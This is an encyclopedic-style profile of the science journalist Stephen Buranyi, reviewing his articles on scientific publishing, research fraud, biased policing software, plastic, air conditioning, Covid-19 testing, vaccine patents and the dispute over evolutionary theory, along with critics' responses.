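# Stephen Buranyi: career and writing as a science journalist

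## Scientific training and first articles, to 2016

Stephen Buranyi is a science writer in London and a former immunology researcher. Buranyi's best-known articles are long reads, the Guardian's series of magazine-length reported pieces, and many are about how scientists fund, publish and argue over research. Longform's *Stephen Buranyi*, a list of recommended journalism, includes three Guardian articles from 2017 to 2019. Buranyi's earliest dated articles are two posts on the London Review of Books blog, from October 2015 and February 2016.

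### Research and teaching

The evidence for a scientific career is one line in an author note. The New York Review of Books' *Stephen Buranyi*, dated March 2019, describes a London science writer and former immunology researcher who was then a visiting lecturer at ESCP Europe, a business school. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but "researcher" could mean a doctoral student, a laboratory assistant or the head of a group, so it does not establish that Buranyi holds a doctorate. The university, degree, dates and branch of immunology are all undocumented.

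A research paper would help, since papers usually list their authors' institutions, but none has been found that is firmly the journalist's. Attributing one to him would require more than a matching name, such as a biography that mentions both the laboratory and the journalism.

Buranyi held the lectureship in March 2019, but the note doesn't include its starting date or subject. A visiting post at a business school could as easily involve writing or the media as science.

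Two other magazines describe Buranyi's journalism but don't mention the laboratory work. Prospect's *Stephen Buranyi* describes the subject of that journalism as "the politics of science". The note is undated, but it appears above an article on Covid-19 testing, so it probably dates from 2020 or later. Of the three notes, it comes closest to describing what Buranyi writes about.

An undated note in the London Review of Books' *Stephen Buranyi* calls Buranyi "an editor at the Guardian". The note seems to date from between February 2016, when the list of posts accompanying it ends, and April 2018, when Buranyi's next post for the blog came out. If so, Buranyi was editing at the Guardian around the time the first long reads appeared there. It is less clear when the job began, what it involved and whether it continued into 2019; the New York Review's note of that year does not mention it.

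### The London Review of Books posts

"Psychedelic Drug Therapy", which the London Review of Books published on 16 October 2015, begins with the arrest of Friederike Meckel, a psychiatrist, in Zurich in late 2009. She then faced several charges under Swiss drug law. Meckel and her husband had been holding group therapy sessions at which therapist and patients took LSD and MDMA (ecstasy). The patients included doctors, academics and lawyers. In Buranyi's account, a former patient had brought her own husband to the sessions to work on their marriage. The husband left her and moved in with the Meckels, and she went to the police.

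Ben Sessa, a British psychiatrist, and Meckel, writing as Friederike Meckel Fischer, had published a longer account of the case earlier in 2015. Their paper, *Underground MDMA-, LSD- and 2-CB-assisted individual and group psychotherapy in Zurich*, describes the method as psycholytic therapy, in which the therapist repeatedly gives low to moderate doses as an aid to psychotherapy. "Psychedelic" therapy in the older sense relies instead on one or a few very high doses. Meckel, who had trained as a doctor in Germany, learned the psycholytic method in a Swiss training group that dated from a brief loosening of the law between 1988 and 1993.

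Ninety-seven of Meckel's clients eventually had drug-assisted therapy, and 60 of them joined the groups. Most had already spent a long time in ordinary therapy with her and, in her judgement, had got stuck. A group met one weekend a month, ten times a year. Saturday was the drug session, usually with MDMA first and LSD later, and on Sunday the participants talked over what had happened. Meckel took the same substances as her clients. She had tried staying sober, but concluded from their descriptions that her guidance worked better when she took the drugs too.

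Buranyi's opening matches this account in outline but differs in some details. Buranyi sets the sessions in a mountain villa, while Sessa and Fischer place them in the couple's home in Zurich. In the later defendant's own version, the husband who "moved in" with the Meckels had nowhere else to stay and lodged with them only briefly, although Sessa and Fischer concede that taking him in departed from the usual boundary between therapist and client.

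Buranyi writes that Meckel did not dispute the charges. At the trial in July 2010, however, the prosecution alleged that the couple were dealing drugs for large profits and endangering society with LSD, and the defence contested the last claim with testimony from six therapists and scientists, which the court rejected. Both accounts are probably correct, in that Meckel admitted giving the sessions but disputed how the prosecution characterised them. She received a fine of 2,000 Swiss francs and a 16-month suspended sentence, and later gave up her qualification as a psychotherapist when the Zurich health authorities threatened to remove her licence.

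The case provides much less evidence about whether the therapy worked. Sessa and Fischer report no serious adverse reactions to the drugs, and improvements at home and at work for almost all the clients. But Meckel did not routinely measure her clients' progress, there was no comparison group, and one of the two people assessing the treatment had also given it.

The second post, "Houses Built on Sand" (12 February 2016), moved from drug law to local government. It starts from a June 2015 report to Parliament by the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the British government. The committee warned that "a substantial proportion of local authorities have reduced effort on adaptation", meaning preparation for the effects of climate change rather than cuts to emissions. Councils were then going through historic budget cuts, and the long-term effects of climate change had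 become a low political priority for them.

In Zurich, the law forbade a treatment that some psychiatrists wanted to study. The councils faced no such ban, but they had less money and a danger whose worst effects lay well beyond the next budget. Both posts begin with a public institution handling a scientific question, a court in one and local councils in the other, so "the politics of science" would already have been a fair description of them.

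### Vice

Buranyi also wrote at least one article for Vice, the online magazine. A Vice listing carries his byline but no title, date or subject.

The only clue to where and when Buranyi's Vice article appeared is that the same list includes Adrianne Jeffries, who was managing editor of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, from October 2014 to September 2016. Buranyi's article may therefore have been a Motherboard piece from about the time of the London Review posts. But a list of this kind can include articles from anywhere on the site, so the piece may equally have come from another part of the magazine or another year. The list is not enough evidence to count Vice as Buranyi's first outlet.

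## Guardian articles on science, technology and climate, 2017 to 2019

Buranyi's earliest Guardian article in Longform's list is "The Hi-Tech War on Science Fraud", from February 2017. Over the next two and a half years, the paper also ran long articles by Buranyi on scientific publishing, biased software, plastic and air conditioning. The one on publishing drew by far the most discussion.

### Research fraud

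Longform's summary of the fraud article mentions a team with "a controversial plan to root fake data out of science", which fits a group at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen proposed three projects to test how well statistical tools detect invented data in the social and medical sciences, and to begin automating such tools. The three had also helped write statcheck, a program that looks for errors in published statistics, and planned to run it on thousands of papers.

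Statcheck relies on a redundancy in the way psychologists report results. They usually give both a test statistic and a p value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Anyone can calculate the p value from the test statistic without the raw data. For example, if a study of two groups of 15 people reports a t statistic of 2.20, the p value should be about 0.036. If the paper gives 0.01 instead, the program flags it.

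Statcheck can wrongly flag a paper when its authors have changed a p value for good reason. A researcher who runs three tests has three chances of a fluke, and one standard remedy is to multiply each p value by three, so 0.036 becomes 0.108. Statcheck recalculates 0.036 and flags the mismatch, but it passes a paper whose authors skipped the correction.

An inconsistency is also weak evidence of fraud. Most people who copy numbers into a manuscript make mistakes, and someone who invents a dataset and then analyses it correctly will print consistent statistics. Catching that person requires a test that looks for oddities in the data themselves, and the Tilburg proposal set out to evaluate such tests.

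### The business of scientific publishing

Buranyi's *Is the staggeringly profitable business of scientific publishing bad for science?*, which the Guardian published on 27 June 2017, opens in 2011, when Claudio Aspesi, an investment analyst in London, bet that Reed Elsevier, the dominant company in the field, was heading for trouble. Every other major analyst expected it to keep growing. The company had annual revenues of more than £6 billion and had come through the move to the internet better than most publishers.

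In scientific publishing, a government typically pays for a scientist's salary and laboratory, directly or through a grant. The scientist writes up the results and submits the paper to a journal. An editor sends it to other scientists for peer review, which they do unpaid, in time that their own universities usually pay for. The publisher then sells the article back to university libraries as part of a subscription, or charges the author or the author's funder a fee, known as an article-processing charge, and makes the article free to read. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), a proposal for an open archive to replace journals, describes universities as paying twice, in salaries to produce the work and in fees to read it.

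*Untangling Academic Publishing* (Fyfe, Coate and colleagues, 2017), a history published a month before Buranyi's article, traces unpaid refereeing to learned societies, whose members had long reviewed each other's papers as a voluntary duty. When commercial publishers moved into research journals after the Second World War, they recruited academics as referees on the same terms. Universities already regarded refereeing as part of an academic's job, so nobody saw a need to pay for it.

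Radio New Zealand interviewed Buranyi about the article on 22 July 2017 for its programme *This Way Up*. RNZ's *The massive business of scientific publishing* (2017) puts the industry's revenues at more than $30 billion a year, between those of music and film, from over 28,000 journals and about 2.5 million new papers. It also quotes the article's claim that journals want new and spectacular results because they have subscriptions to sell, and that scientists know this and choose their submissions to suit. If Buranyi is right, publishers have some influence over which research gets done.

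### Robert Maxwell and Pergamon

Much of the article is about Robert Maxwell, the Czechoslovak-born British publisher who built Pergamon Press. Robert Miranda, a former Pergamon executive, gives a much fonder account in *Robert Maxwell*. According to Miranda, Maxwell was a British army captain working on press matters in occupied Berlin when he met Ferdinand Springer, a German scientific publisher with no telephone, petrol or paper. Maxwell found him supplies. He also noticed that German scientists had kept working through the war and that hardly anyone abroad had read their results. He began by distributing German journals, then bought a struggling British-German joint venture and renamed it Pergamon.

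Maxwell's main insight was that new journals expanded the market, though his competitors complained that his new titles were diluting it. In a passage reprinted in The Taper's *Weekend Big Deal Long Read*, Buranyi explains that a new journal of nuclear energy took no sales from an existing journal of nuclear physics. The two contained different discoveries, so scientists asked their libraries for both. A publisher with three times as many journals could therefore expect to make about three times as much money.

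Maxwell needed editors and authors to fill those journals, and he went to great lengths to please them. According to The Taper's extracts, he rented a lakeside house during a conference in Geneva and provided drink, cigars and sailing trips. Scientific societies that let Pergamon run their journals got dinners at his estate and a cheque for a few thousand pounds. Miranda, who was often in the room, recalls a contract renewal with the Franklin Institute at which Maxwell dropped Pergamon's own terms and agreed to everything the institute's board wanted. Miranda told him that anyone else would have lost their job over such a deal. Maxwell replied, "now you put it right", and the staff did.

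The generosity helped Maxwell when Leasco, an American computer company, tried to take Pergamon from him. The editors-in-chief of the major journals told Leasco they would take their journals elsewhere if Maxwell left. Miranda credits this support with helping him regain control after nearly five years.

Maxwell sold libraries calendar-year subscriptions based on the number of volumes announced in advance, then announced extra volumes, so Pergamon could bill the same library two or three times in a year. When the pound weakened, he started invoicing in dollars, yen and Deutschmarks while still paying his printers in pounds, and profits rose substantially. Miranda presents all of this as ingenuity, and other publishers soon copied the billing. Miranda's admiration for Maxwell makes these details more credible, since a hostile biographer would have gone looking for them.

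Maxwell sold Pergamon to Elsevier, a Dutch competitor, for £440 million in 1991. Improbable Research's *A look at how science publishing became a juggernaut industry* highlighted a passage from Buranyi's article that gives the buyer's view secondhand. In this account, building a journal takes years of dinners, marketing and slow sales, but the new owner of an established journal can stop doing most of that, "and then the cash just pours out".

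### Why libraries could not switch

Unlike buyers in most markets, a library that dislikes a journal's price can't go to another seller, because an article in one journal is no substitute for an article in another. A chemist who needs a particular result needs the paper that contains it, and only one publisher has that paper. Buranyi describes the outcome as "thousands of tiny monopolies".

The scientists who requested journals also didn't pay for them; their libraries did, so a higher price did little to reduce demand. Buranyi quotes a 1988 interview in which Maxwell told his own magazine, *Global Business*, that scientists care less about prices than other professionals do, "mainly because they are not spending their own money". Maxwell called the result "a perpetual financing machine".

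Librarians shared the article, perhaps because it explained their own position so well. A librarian at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore passed it on to colleagues. In April 2019 The Taper, a blog of the University of Virginia's library, chose it as the first in a series of recommended readings on the "Big Deal", in which a library buys a publisher's journals as one large package. The blog described the article's account of what is wrong with publishing as good but familiar, and preferred the Maxwell story as a reminder that the system was not inevitable and that a few individuals might be responsible for a fair amount of it.

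### Objections

The historians would probably disagree with that last point. Fyfe and colleagues also give Pergamon a leading part, along with Elsevier, and describe much the same strategy of starting journals in new sub-disciplines, selling to institutions rather than individuals, and publishing in English for an international market. But they say the arrangement suited researchers well from the 1950s to the 1980s. Governments were paying for more scientists and for the libraries to serve them, and the new journals gave young fields somewhere to publish.

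It broke down when funding stopped keeping pace. British inflation, which had averaged 4% in the 1950s and 1960s, was over 14% in the late 1970s. The government then restricted university funding, the weaker pound made foreign journals more expensive, and researchers kept producing more papers. British university libraries spent £47 million on journals in 1993 and £180 million in 2014, an increase of 280%, while retail prices rose by 82%. The monopoly that Buranyi describes explains why libraries had no alternative, but explaining the timing of the crisis also requires the history of public spending.

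The day after publication, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has written about the economics of journals, replied in *Re: Is the staggeringly profitable business of scientific publishing bad for science?* (Odlyzko, 2017). He called Buranyi's piece "a very nice article" with "some serious distortions". He mainly objected that Buranyi runs together several problems, of which high profits are only one.

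Another is cost. Odlyzko estimates that Elsevier and many non-profit societies collect about $5,000 for each article, and that a tenth of this would pay for peer-reviewed journals of similar quality. At a profit margin of 38%, about $1,900 of the $5,000 is profit. A publisher that gave up all of it would still collect about $3,100, roughly six times what Odlyzko considers necessary. He mostly blames the inertia of academics, who could change the system but are hard to coordinate.

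Odlyzko also doubts that the journals distort science. He thinks they reflect how scientists already compete, and that the same problems would remain "even if Elsevier gave away its journals". This seems to me the hardest of his objections to settle.

Non-profit societies also publish journals that favour striking results, which supports his argument. But Fyfe and colleagues find that control over peer review and measures of prestige has passed from scholarly communities to publishers since the 1960s, so publishers now play a part in what journals favour.

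Odlyzko is kinder to Maxwell than Buranyi is. Maxwell saw that research was expanding and served new fields that the professional societies were neglecting. Odlyzko had heard of no case of Maxwell interfering with what his journals printed, and Miranda likewise recalls that editors chose their own boards and papers.

When the columnist George Monbiot made a similar attack on academic publishers in the Guardian in 2011, The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a publishing-industry blog, accused him of ignoring "basic economic realities". Buranyi's article got a mixed but friendlier reception on at least one discussion list, where, on the morning it appeared, Hicks (2017) recommended it as "controversial, and thought provoking".

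### Profits since 2017

The crash Aspesi predicted has not come. Fyfe (2015), in *Why journals should not forget their past*, reported that Reed Elsevier's scientific division made an adjusted operating profit of £762 million in 2014, a margin of 37%. The company is now called RELX, and its *Key financial data* put the division's 2025 adjusted operating profit at £1,035 million on revenue of £2,714 million, which works out at a margin of 38%. The two margins are not strictly comparable because the company has changed how it divides up its business, notably by moving print into a separate category.

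Only part of these profits comes from journals. Erik Engstrom, RELX's chief executive, said in *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) that primary research brings in a little over half of the division's revenue, and databases, tools and electronic reference works about 40%. RELX doesn't give a separate margin for each. In the first half of 2026, the division's underlying revenue grew by 6% and its profit by 8%. Submissions rose by more than 20% but published articles by only 7%, which Engstrom attributed to greater selectivity.

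More of the money now comes from authors' fees. *APCs and citation impact of Gold OA articles authored by Ukrainian scholars* (2025) cites an estimate that six large publishers, including Elsevier, took $8.3 billion in article-processing charges between 2019 and 2022. These fees should in principle make competition easier, since authors can choose a cheaper journal in a way that readers can't. But careers depend on publishing in prestigious journals, so many authors will pay for the name.

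Three British universities ended their agreements with Elsevier in 2025 because of the cost, according to the same paper. Libraries that cancel do without the articles or get them some other way, rather than buying them from a cheaper supplier. All the academics interviewed for *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026) thought the system absurd, and one called it "parasitic". Their complaints are similar to those Buranyi made nine years earlier.

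### Biased software

The Guardian published "Rise of the racist robots" on 8 August 2017. Its summary line, reproduced in a Dawson College listing, applies the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to machines that learn from prejudiced data and will therefore reproduce the prejudice. The New Statesman had published an article with almost the same headline, *The rise of the racist robots* (Tait, 2016), ten months earlier.

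The best example in Buranyi's *Rise of the racist robots* (2017) is PredPol, a program American police departments used to predict where crime was likely to happen next. Buranyi interviewed Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit in San Francisco. In 2016 Lum and a co-author had shown that PredPol could get stuck in a feedback loop, repeatedly sending police to neighbourhoods where most residents were black or brown.

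The loop arises because the program learns from crime that the police have recorded, and what they record depends partly on where they are. Two neighbourhoods might have the same amount of crime, but 20 police officers in the first and 10 in the second. If each officer records five offences a month, the records will show 100 offences in the first and 50 in the second. A program that assigns officers in proportion to those records will send 20 and 10 again the next month, so the imbalance will last indefinitely, and each month's data will appear to justify it. If the program instead concentrates officers in the area with the most recorded crime, the gap will grow.

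Nobody in this example has to be prejudiced after the first month, and the program needs no data on race. Scientific American's *How a Machine Learns Prejudice* puts more weight on the people who create the software, but replacing them would not help here, because the bias is in the records. The example assumes that recorded crime rises with the number of officers. That is plausible for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking, but much less so for burglaries, which victims report.

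Samuel Sinyangwe, an activist and policy researcher, told Buranyi that such software was "especially nefarious" because it let the police say "we're just doing what the math tells us". Lum's result was a warning about what one program could do in 2016. It does not establish how often the loop occurred in police departments or how later software behaves.

### The March for Science

Buranyi returned to the London Review of Books blog on 16 April 2018 with a post about the second March for Science. The first, in April 2017, responded to the threat that the incoming Trump administration posed to American scientists. According to Stephens and colleagues (2021), around 10,000 people marched in London that year, from the Science Museum to Parliament Square. A year later, Buranyi found fewer than a hundred people outside the Ministry of Defence. The march in Boston that weekend was also smaller than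 the year before.

Buranyi's opening suggests that one reason is the specific threat around which the first march had formed. It is hard to get people to march a second time for science in general.

### Plastic

In "The plastic backlash", published on 13 November 2018, Buranyi asked why the public had so suddenly turned against plastic and whether the anger would achieve anything. *The Plastic Backlash*, a notice from a product-stewardship group, identifies the article as a Guardian long read.

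Buranyi traced part of the explanation to an earlier wave of hostility to plastic, which oil, chemical, drinks and packaging companies had defused by shifting the blame for litter from the makers of disposable packaging to the people who dropped it. His example was a 1965 editorial in an American packaging journal, headlined "Guns Don't Kill People", which blamed litterbugs. The food-policy site TABLE also highlighted the article's account of recycling, which is harder for plastic than for glass or metal.

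Food Packaging Forum's *Thoughts on 'plastic backlash'* describes Buranyi's conclusion as cautiously hopeful. Buranyi sees plastic as the most visible product of half a century of heavy consumption, so getting rid of it would not solve the larger problem, but a victory over plastic might be a model for action on climate change. The two claims are slightly in tension, because people can give up a plastic bag without changing much else, which may be why the campaign caught on.

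### Air conditioning

In August 2019 Buranyi wrote directly about climate change in "The Air Conditioning Trap". Hotter weather leads people to buy air conditioners, and the power stations that run them emit carbon dioxide, which makes the weather hotter.

*Air Conditioning is Warming the Earth*, a blog post about the article, quotes its main figures. The world then had just over a billion single-room air conditioners, about one for every seven people, and several reports projected more than 4.5 billion by 2050. The United States already used as much electricity for cooling as Britain used in total. If other countries caught up, the International Energy Agency expected air conditioning to use about 13% of the world's electricity and produce 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly India's emissions at the time. The projections date from 2019, and the emissions figure depends heavily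 on how countries generate their power.

The post's one criticism was that Buranyi had left out refrigerants, the chemicals that carry heat out of a room. If they escape, some of them warm the atmosphere 1,000 to 9,000 times as much as carbon dioxide does. The omission is significant because cleaner electricity would weaken the loop Buranyi describes but would not reduce the warming from leaked refrigerants, which requires different chemicals and careful disposal.

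The Guardian's Long Read podcast later reissued the piece as a "classic" from its archives, with a new introduction by Buranyi.

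## Medicine, Hungary and the evolution dispute, from 2020

By April 2020, Buranyi was writing about the pandemic. Over the next year he covered the World Health Organization (WHO), coronavirus testing and vaccine patents. His most disputed article, published in June 2022, was about evolution.

### The WHO and testing

The Guardian published Buranyi's article on the WHO on 10 April 2020, while Donald Trump was attacking the organisation and several of its most powerful members were ignoring its advice. *La OMS vs. el coronavirus* (Kukso, 2020) summarised it in Spanish for a journalism course. In Buranyi's account, the WHO has 194 member states and a great deal of responsibility, but unlike the World Trade Organization it can't compel its members to do anything or punish them if they refuse.

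Critics accused Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, of being soft on China, one of the countries that backed his election in 2017. A less sinister explanation may be that the WHO can't force governments to share information, so it has to stay on good terms with them.

Three weeks later, in Prospect's *Inside Germany’s Covid-19 testing masterclass* (2020), Buranyi compared the German and British responses. His main example was Rhein-Neckar, a district of more than 600,000 people that includes Heidelberg. A local hospital reported its first case on 27 February. The next day the health authority began moving staff from dentistry and children's health to work in call centres and on test data. It recruited 11 medical students at first and had 120 a week later. Staff tested people with symptoms, traced their contacts and isolated anyone who might spread the virus. Medics in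 a "corona-taxi" checked on infected people at home.

In Britain, by contrast, Public Health England initially ran all the tests in eight of its own laboratories, with capacity for 1,000 a day. Researchers with suitable equipment told Buranyi that they had offered to help in March but the agency had ignored them or turned them down. In the week of 16 March, Germany was doing more than 15,000 tests a day and had completed 400,000 since February, while Britain had done fewer than 40,000 in total.

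Buranyi doesn't think decentralisation alone explains why Germany did better. A German researcher told him that some local authorities had been "helpless in the beginning". Higher levels of government bought test kits in bulk for them, and the national disease institute issued guidance that nearly everyone followed voluntarily.

Buranyi's evidence that Britain tested too little and too late is strong, but how much this explains the difference in deaths between Britain and Germany is less clear. Rhein-Neckar had recorded 35 deaths by 27 April, and would have had more than 200 at the British rate. However, the district was doing better than Germany as a whole, and the two countries also differed in hospital capacity and probably in who caught the virus first. Several of Buranyi's German interviewees ran the programmes whose success they described.

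### Vaccines and patents

The New York Times published Buranyi's "Big Pharma Is Fooling Us" on 17 December 2020. In spring 2021, Prospect published "Big Pharma did not save the day", his long case against the drug industry.

Drug companies usually defend high prices by arguing that research is expensive and mostly fails. Only about 14% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. Buranyi replies that governments took on much of this risk for the Covid-19 vaccines. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, gave the industry $18 billion. None of the first three successful vaccines came from a large company's own research. Pfizer's came from the small German firm BioNTech, AstraZeneca's came from Oxford University, and Moderna was a medium-sized company. The companies still kept control of the patents and manufacturing methods.

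Buranyi argues that this slowed production. Moderna's vaccine was stable at higher temperatures than Pfizer's, which made it easier to transport, while Pfizer's needed 70% less RNA per dose. Each company therefore knew something that could have helped the other. In the 1940s the US War Production Board had made drug companies share their methods for producing penicillin, and output rose more than tenfold in two years. The WHO set up a similar pool for Covid-19, but no company had contributed to it when Buranyi wrote. By then health workers had given about 400 million doses worldwide, but fewer than 8 million of them, or under 2%, in Africa, which has about a sixth of the world's people.

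In April 2021, the American socialist magazine Jacobin published an interview with Buranyi titled *Drug Companies Took None of the Risks to Develop the COVID-19 Vaccine*. The word "none" goes further than the Prospect article, and the evidence better supports "less risk than usual". Pfizer accepted a $2 billion advance order from the American government, and Germany paid part of the research costs, but Pfizer had turned down Warp Speed's development money. An advance order guarantees a buyer for a vaccine that works but doesn't necessarily cover the cost of one that fails, and Merck had abandoned its vaccine trials in January 2021.

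Meigs (2021), in *Thank God for Big Pharma*, took the opposite view of the industry. He began with a televised debate in March 2020 in which Senator Bernie Sanders called the people running it "a bunch of crooks". Buranyi's own article contains some of the best evidence for Meigs's side. Most scientists had expected the first successful vaccine in mid-2021, but three vaccines had good trial results by November 2020. Researchers told Buranyi they were awed by how quickly Pfizer had completed a 43,000-person trial and equipped a factory.

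The two sides mostly disagree about what would have happened under different rules. The penicillin example is good evidence that sharing can increase production of an existing drug, but weaker evidence about whether companies would have moved as fast in 2020 if they had expected to lose their patents.

### Long Sars and Viktor Orbán

Buranyi wrote about medicine again on 5 July 2022, in a London Review of Books blog post on the lasting effects of Sars. The disease reached Toronto in February 2003 and infected 241 people there, 41 of whom died. A team at St John's Rehab Hospital followed 50 patients who still had symptoms. According to Buranyi, funding shrank as interest in Sars faded, and after a few years the team stopped its physiological tests. It continued to record only the patients' psychological state and the symptoms they reported.

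The research funding stopped before anyone knew why the results would be useful. When doctors later wanted to compare long Sars with long Covid, they could learn how the Toronto patients felt in those later years, but much less about what was physically wrong with them. Buranyi's article on scientific publishing also dealt with how money affects what scientists find out.

Buranyi's post of 8 June 2022 is less like the rest of his work. It begins with Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, who had won another election that April and would soon pass Angela Merkel as Europe's longest-ruling leader of the century. Buranyi writes that Orbán appeals to the nativist right abroad because he has succeeded on a platform openly opposed to liberal values. In May, CPAC, an American conservative conference, had held a European meeting in Budapest, with Donald Trump appearing by video.

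### Two views of evolutionary theory

"Do we need a new theory of evolution?", a Guardian long read published on 28 June 2022, is about a dispute over the modern synthesis. Biologists developed this theory in the 1930s and 1940s by combining Darwin's natural selection with genetics. In this theory, evolution is a change in how common genetic variants are.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rabbits carry a variant that protects them from a virus, and these rabbits leave twice as many surviving young as the others. If we ignore the complications of sexual reproduction, carriers go from 10% of the population to 18% in one generation and 31% in the next. Mutation supplies the variants. Chance also makes some of them more or less common, which is called genetic drift.

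Two groups of biologists had debated the theory in Nature in 2014. Laland, Wray and Hoekstra, in *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?*, gave opposite answers, each side with several co-authors. Kevin Laland's side wanted an "extended evolutionary synthesis" that would give four processes a larger role:

- **Developmental bias:** the way organisms grow makes some forms likelier than others. In one group of more than 1,000 centipede species, every species has an odd number of leg-bearing segments.
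- **Plasticity:** the same genes can produce different traits in different conditions, as when a plant's leaves change shape with the water in the soil.
- **Niche construction:** organisms change their surroundings, and this affects which traits selection favours. Termites, for instance, adapt to mounds that they built.
- **Inheritance beyond genes:** parents also pass on learned behaviour, altered environments and chemical marks that affect how genes work.

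Laland and colleagues argue that standard theory treats all four as results of evolution, when they are also causes. Plasticity is probably the clearest example. A fish that moves to a new habitat might develop a different jaw because its diet has changed. If the new jaw is useful, selection can then favour genes that produce it more reliably, so the genetic change comes after the trait.

Wray, Hoekstra and colleagues agreed that the four processes matter and said that they too studied them. But they saw no need for a new name. Darwin had already written a book about earthworms adapting to soil that they had altered. The group argued that other biologists could make an equally good case for other neglected subjects, such as interactions between genes. They also thought there was less evidence than Laland's side suggested. Few examples of plasticity leading genetic change came from outside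 the laboratory, and the group knew of no new trait with a purely non-genetic basis.

Some of this disagreement is about words, because both sides accept that the processes exist. But biologists could find out how often a plastic change comes first by studying wild populations. Lewens (2020), in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, also separates several disagreements within the debate and suggests that a pragmatic approach to research might resolve it.

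### The biologists' replies

Buranyi presented the dispute as a fight over the future of biology. His evidence included a Royal Society conference on new trends in evolution, which prompted 23 of the society's fellows to write a letter of protest. The article opened with the usual story of how the eye gradually improved. According to Buranyi, that story takes light-sensitive cells, lenses and irises for granted, and a growing number of scientists find it "absurdly crude and misleading".

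Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist whom the article mentions as a defender of standard theory, responded on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He argued that biologists do have a good account of how eyes could evolve, have not neglected plasticity, and rejected large single-step mutations for good reasons. He also said that Buranyi had left out the most radical part of "punctuated equilibrium", a 1972 theory of evolution in bursts, and that the dispute was an ordinary scientific debate rather than a "culture war".

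Coyne is largely right about the eye. Living species have eyes at many stages between a light-sensitive patch and a camera-like eye, and each stage is useful to its owner. In 1994 Nilsson and Pelger estimated that selection could turn the patch into a camera-like eye in a few hundred thousand years. Their model begins with the patch, so it doesn't explain where light sensitivity came from. On that question, PZ Myers, another biologist, points out in Freethought Blogs' *Not impressed by the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* that some ordinary organic molecules change shape when they absorb light, and that even single-celled organisms respond to light.

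The "culture war" objection is less convincing. Buranyi took the phrase from an exchange at a 2017 conference, where Massimo Pigliucci, a supporter of the extended synthesis, reportedly accepted it and said his side would win. Scientists also don't normally handle a disagreement about evidence by protesting against a conference, as twenty-three fellows did.

Coyne wrote a letter to the Guardian with Brian and Deborah Charlesworth, evolutionary biologists at Edinburgh. The paper first printed three other letters, one of them a joke about letting the fittest theory survive, and then published theirs. In a covering note that Why Evolution Is True reproduced, Brian Charlesworth listed factual errors. For example, Buranyi had called the geneticist Sewall Wright a livestock breeder and written that genes were "mutating at a very high rate".

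The second error is more serious because it concerns the neutral theory, the main addition to evolutionary theory in the 1960s. The theory holds that many changes in DNA don't affect survival and spread by drift alone. Suppose a population has 2N copies of a gene, each with a probability u of a new neutral mutation per generation. About 2Nu new mutations will then arise each generation. Each has a 1/2N chance of eventually replacing every other version, so the expected rate of replacement is 2Nu × 1/2N, or u. The rate of neutral evolution therefore equals the neutral mutation rate, whatever the population's size. This rate is low, at about one in 100 million per generation for each site in human DNA.

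Myers also criticized the reporting because Buranyi linked to the Nature debate but mentioned only the side that wanted a new theory. The criticism is fair, although Buranyi interviewed several opponents of the extended synthesis, including both Charlesworths. Myers liked the ending better, where the biologist Eugene Koonin told Buranyi that there could be no single theory of evolution.

### Plasticity and mutation

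Buranyi wrote that plasticity was "virtually unknown" to biologists in many fields and that undergraduates were unlikely to hear about it. Coyne found a whole section on it in a 1998 textbook by Douglas Futuyma. That is hard to reconcile with Buranyi's description, although a textbook section doesn't prove that lecturers teach the subject. Futuyma wrote to the Guardian that biologists had studied plasticity extensively since the 1940s, but the newspaper did not print his letter.

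But Coyne mostly explains how plasticity evolves. If an Arctic hare faces snow every winter and bare ground every summer, selection will favour genes that change its coat with the season. Laland's side accepts this but claims that plasticity can also start the process, by producing a new trait that genes later fix in place. In the letter, which Why Evolution Is True also reproduced, Futuyma says that biologists have recognized this possibility since the 1950s but have only recently found evidence of it in nature, and that nobody knows how often it happens. So Buranyi was wrong to present plasticity as a neglected discovery, though he was right that an important question about it remains open.

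Coyne's objection about mutation is weaker. Buranyi had described the "mutationists", early geneticists who thought mutation played a creative part in evolution, and said that the modern synthesis had buried their ideas too thoroughly. Coyne accused him of confusing the claim that single large mutations create complex features without selection, which the evidence is against, with the claim that mutation is important, which "NOBODY DENIES".

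Arlin Stoltzfus, a computational biologist whom Buranyi interviewed, gives a different history in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"* (2017). He argues that the original modern synthesis held that evolution works by shifting the frequencies of many small variants already in a population, without new mutations taking a direct part. If so, its founders accepted mutation as the ultimate source of variation but thought it had little influence on the course of evolution.

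The difference affects what biologists should expect to see. A population of a million people has two million copies of each site, so at the human mutation rate above, a new mutation will appear at a particular site about once every 50 generations. If adaptation has to wait for that mutation, the mutation rate helps determine the speed of evolution, and more frequent mutations get an earlier chance to spread. If the population already has all the variation it needs, the rate hardly matters in the short run.

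In *Mutationism and the dual causation of evolutionary change*, Stoltzfus also says the early mutationist view combined mutation with selection, which contradicts Coyne's description of it. Stoltzfus takes part in this argument, so his history isn't neutral. But Buranyi had a reasonable basis for the passage, and Coyne's evidence against large mutations doesn't address it.

### A defence, and the creationists

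Laurence Moran, a biochemist, defended most of Buranyi's article in *Do we need a new theory of evolution?* (Sandwalk, 2022). He thought Buranyi had done "a pretty good job" apart from the first four paragraphs, which he called extremely misleading. Moran has no sympathy for the extended synthesis, but he liked Buranyi's treatment of drift, and especially of Michael Lynch, a geneticist who argues that much of the complex organisation of DNA arose by chance. Moran thinks that many scientists still give natural selection too much credit, and that Coyne and the Charlesworths barely mentioned the neutral theory in their letter.

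Moran isn't an impartial judge. He disclosed that Buranyi had interviewed him for the article, and the article supports a view Moran has held for years. But he had no reason to be generous to a piece that gave so much space to people he considers misguided. His assessment also fits the objections fairly well, since the worst errors about the eye are in the opening.

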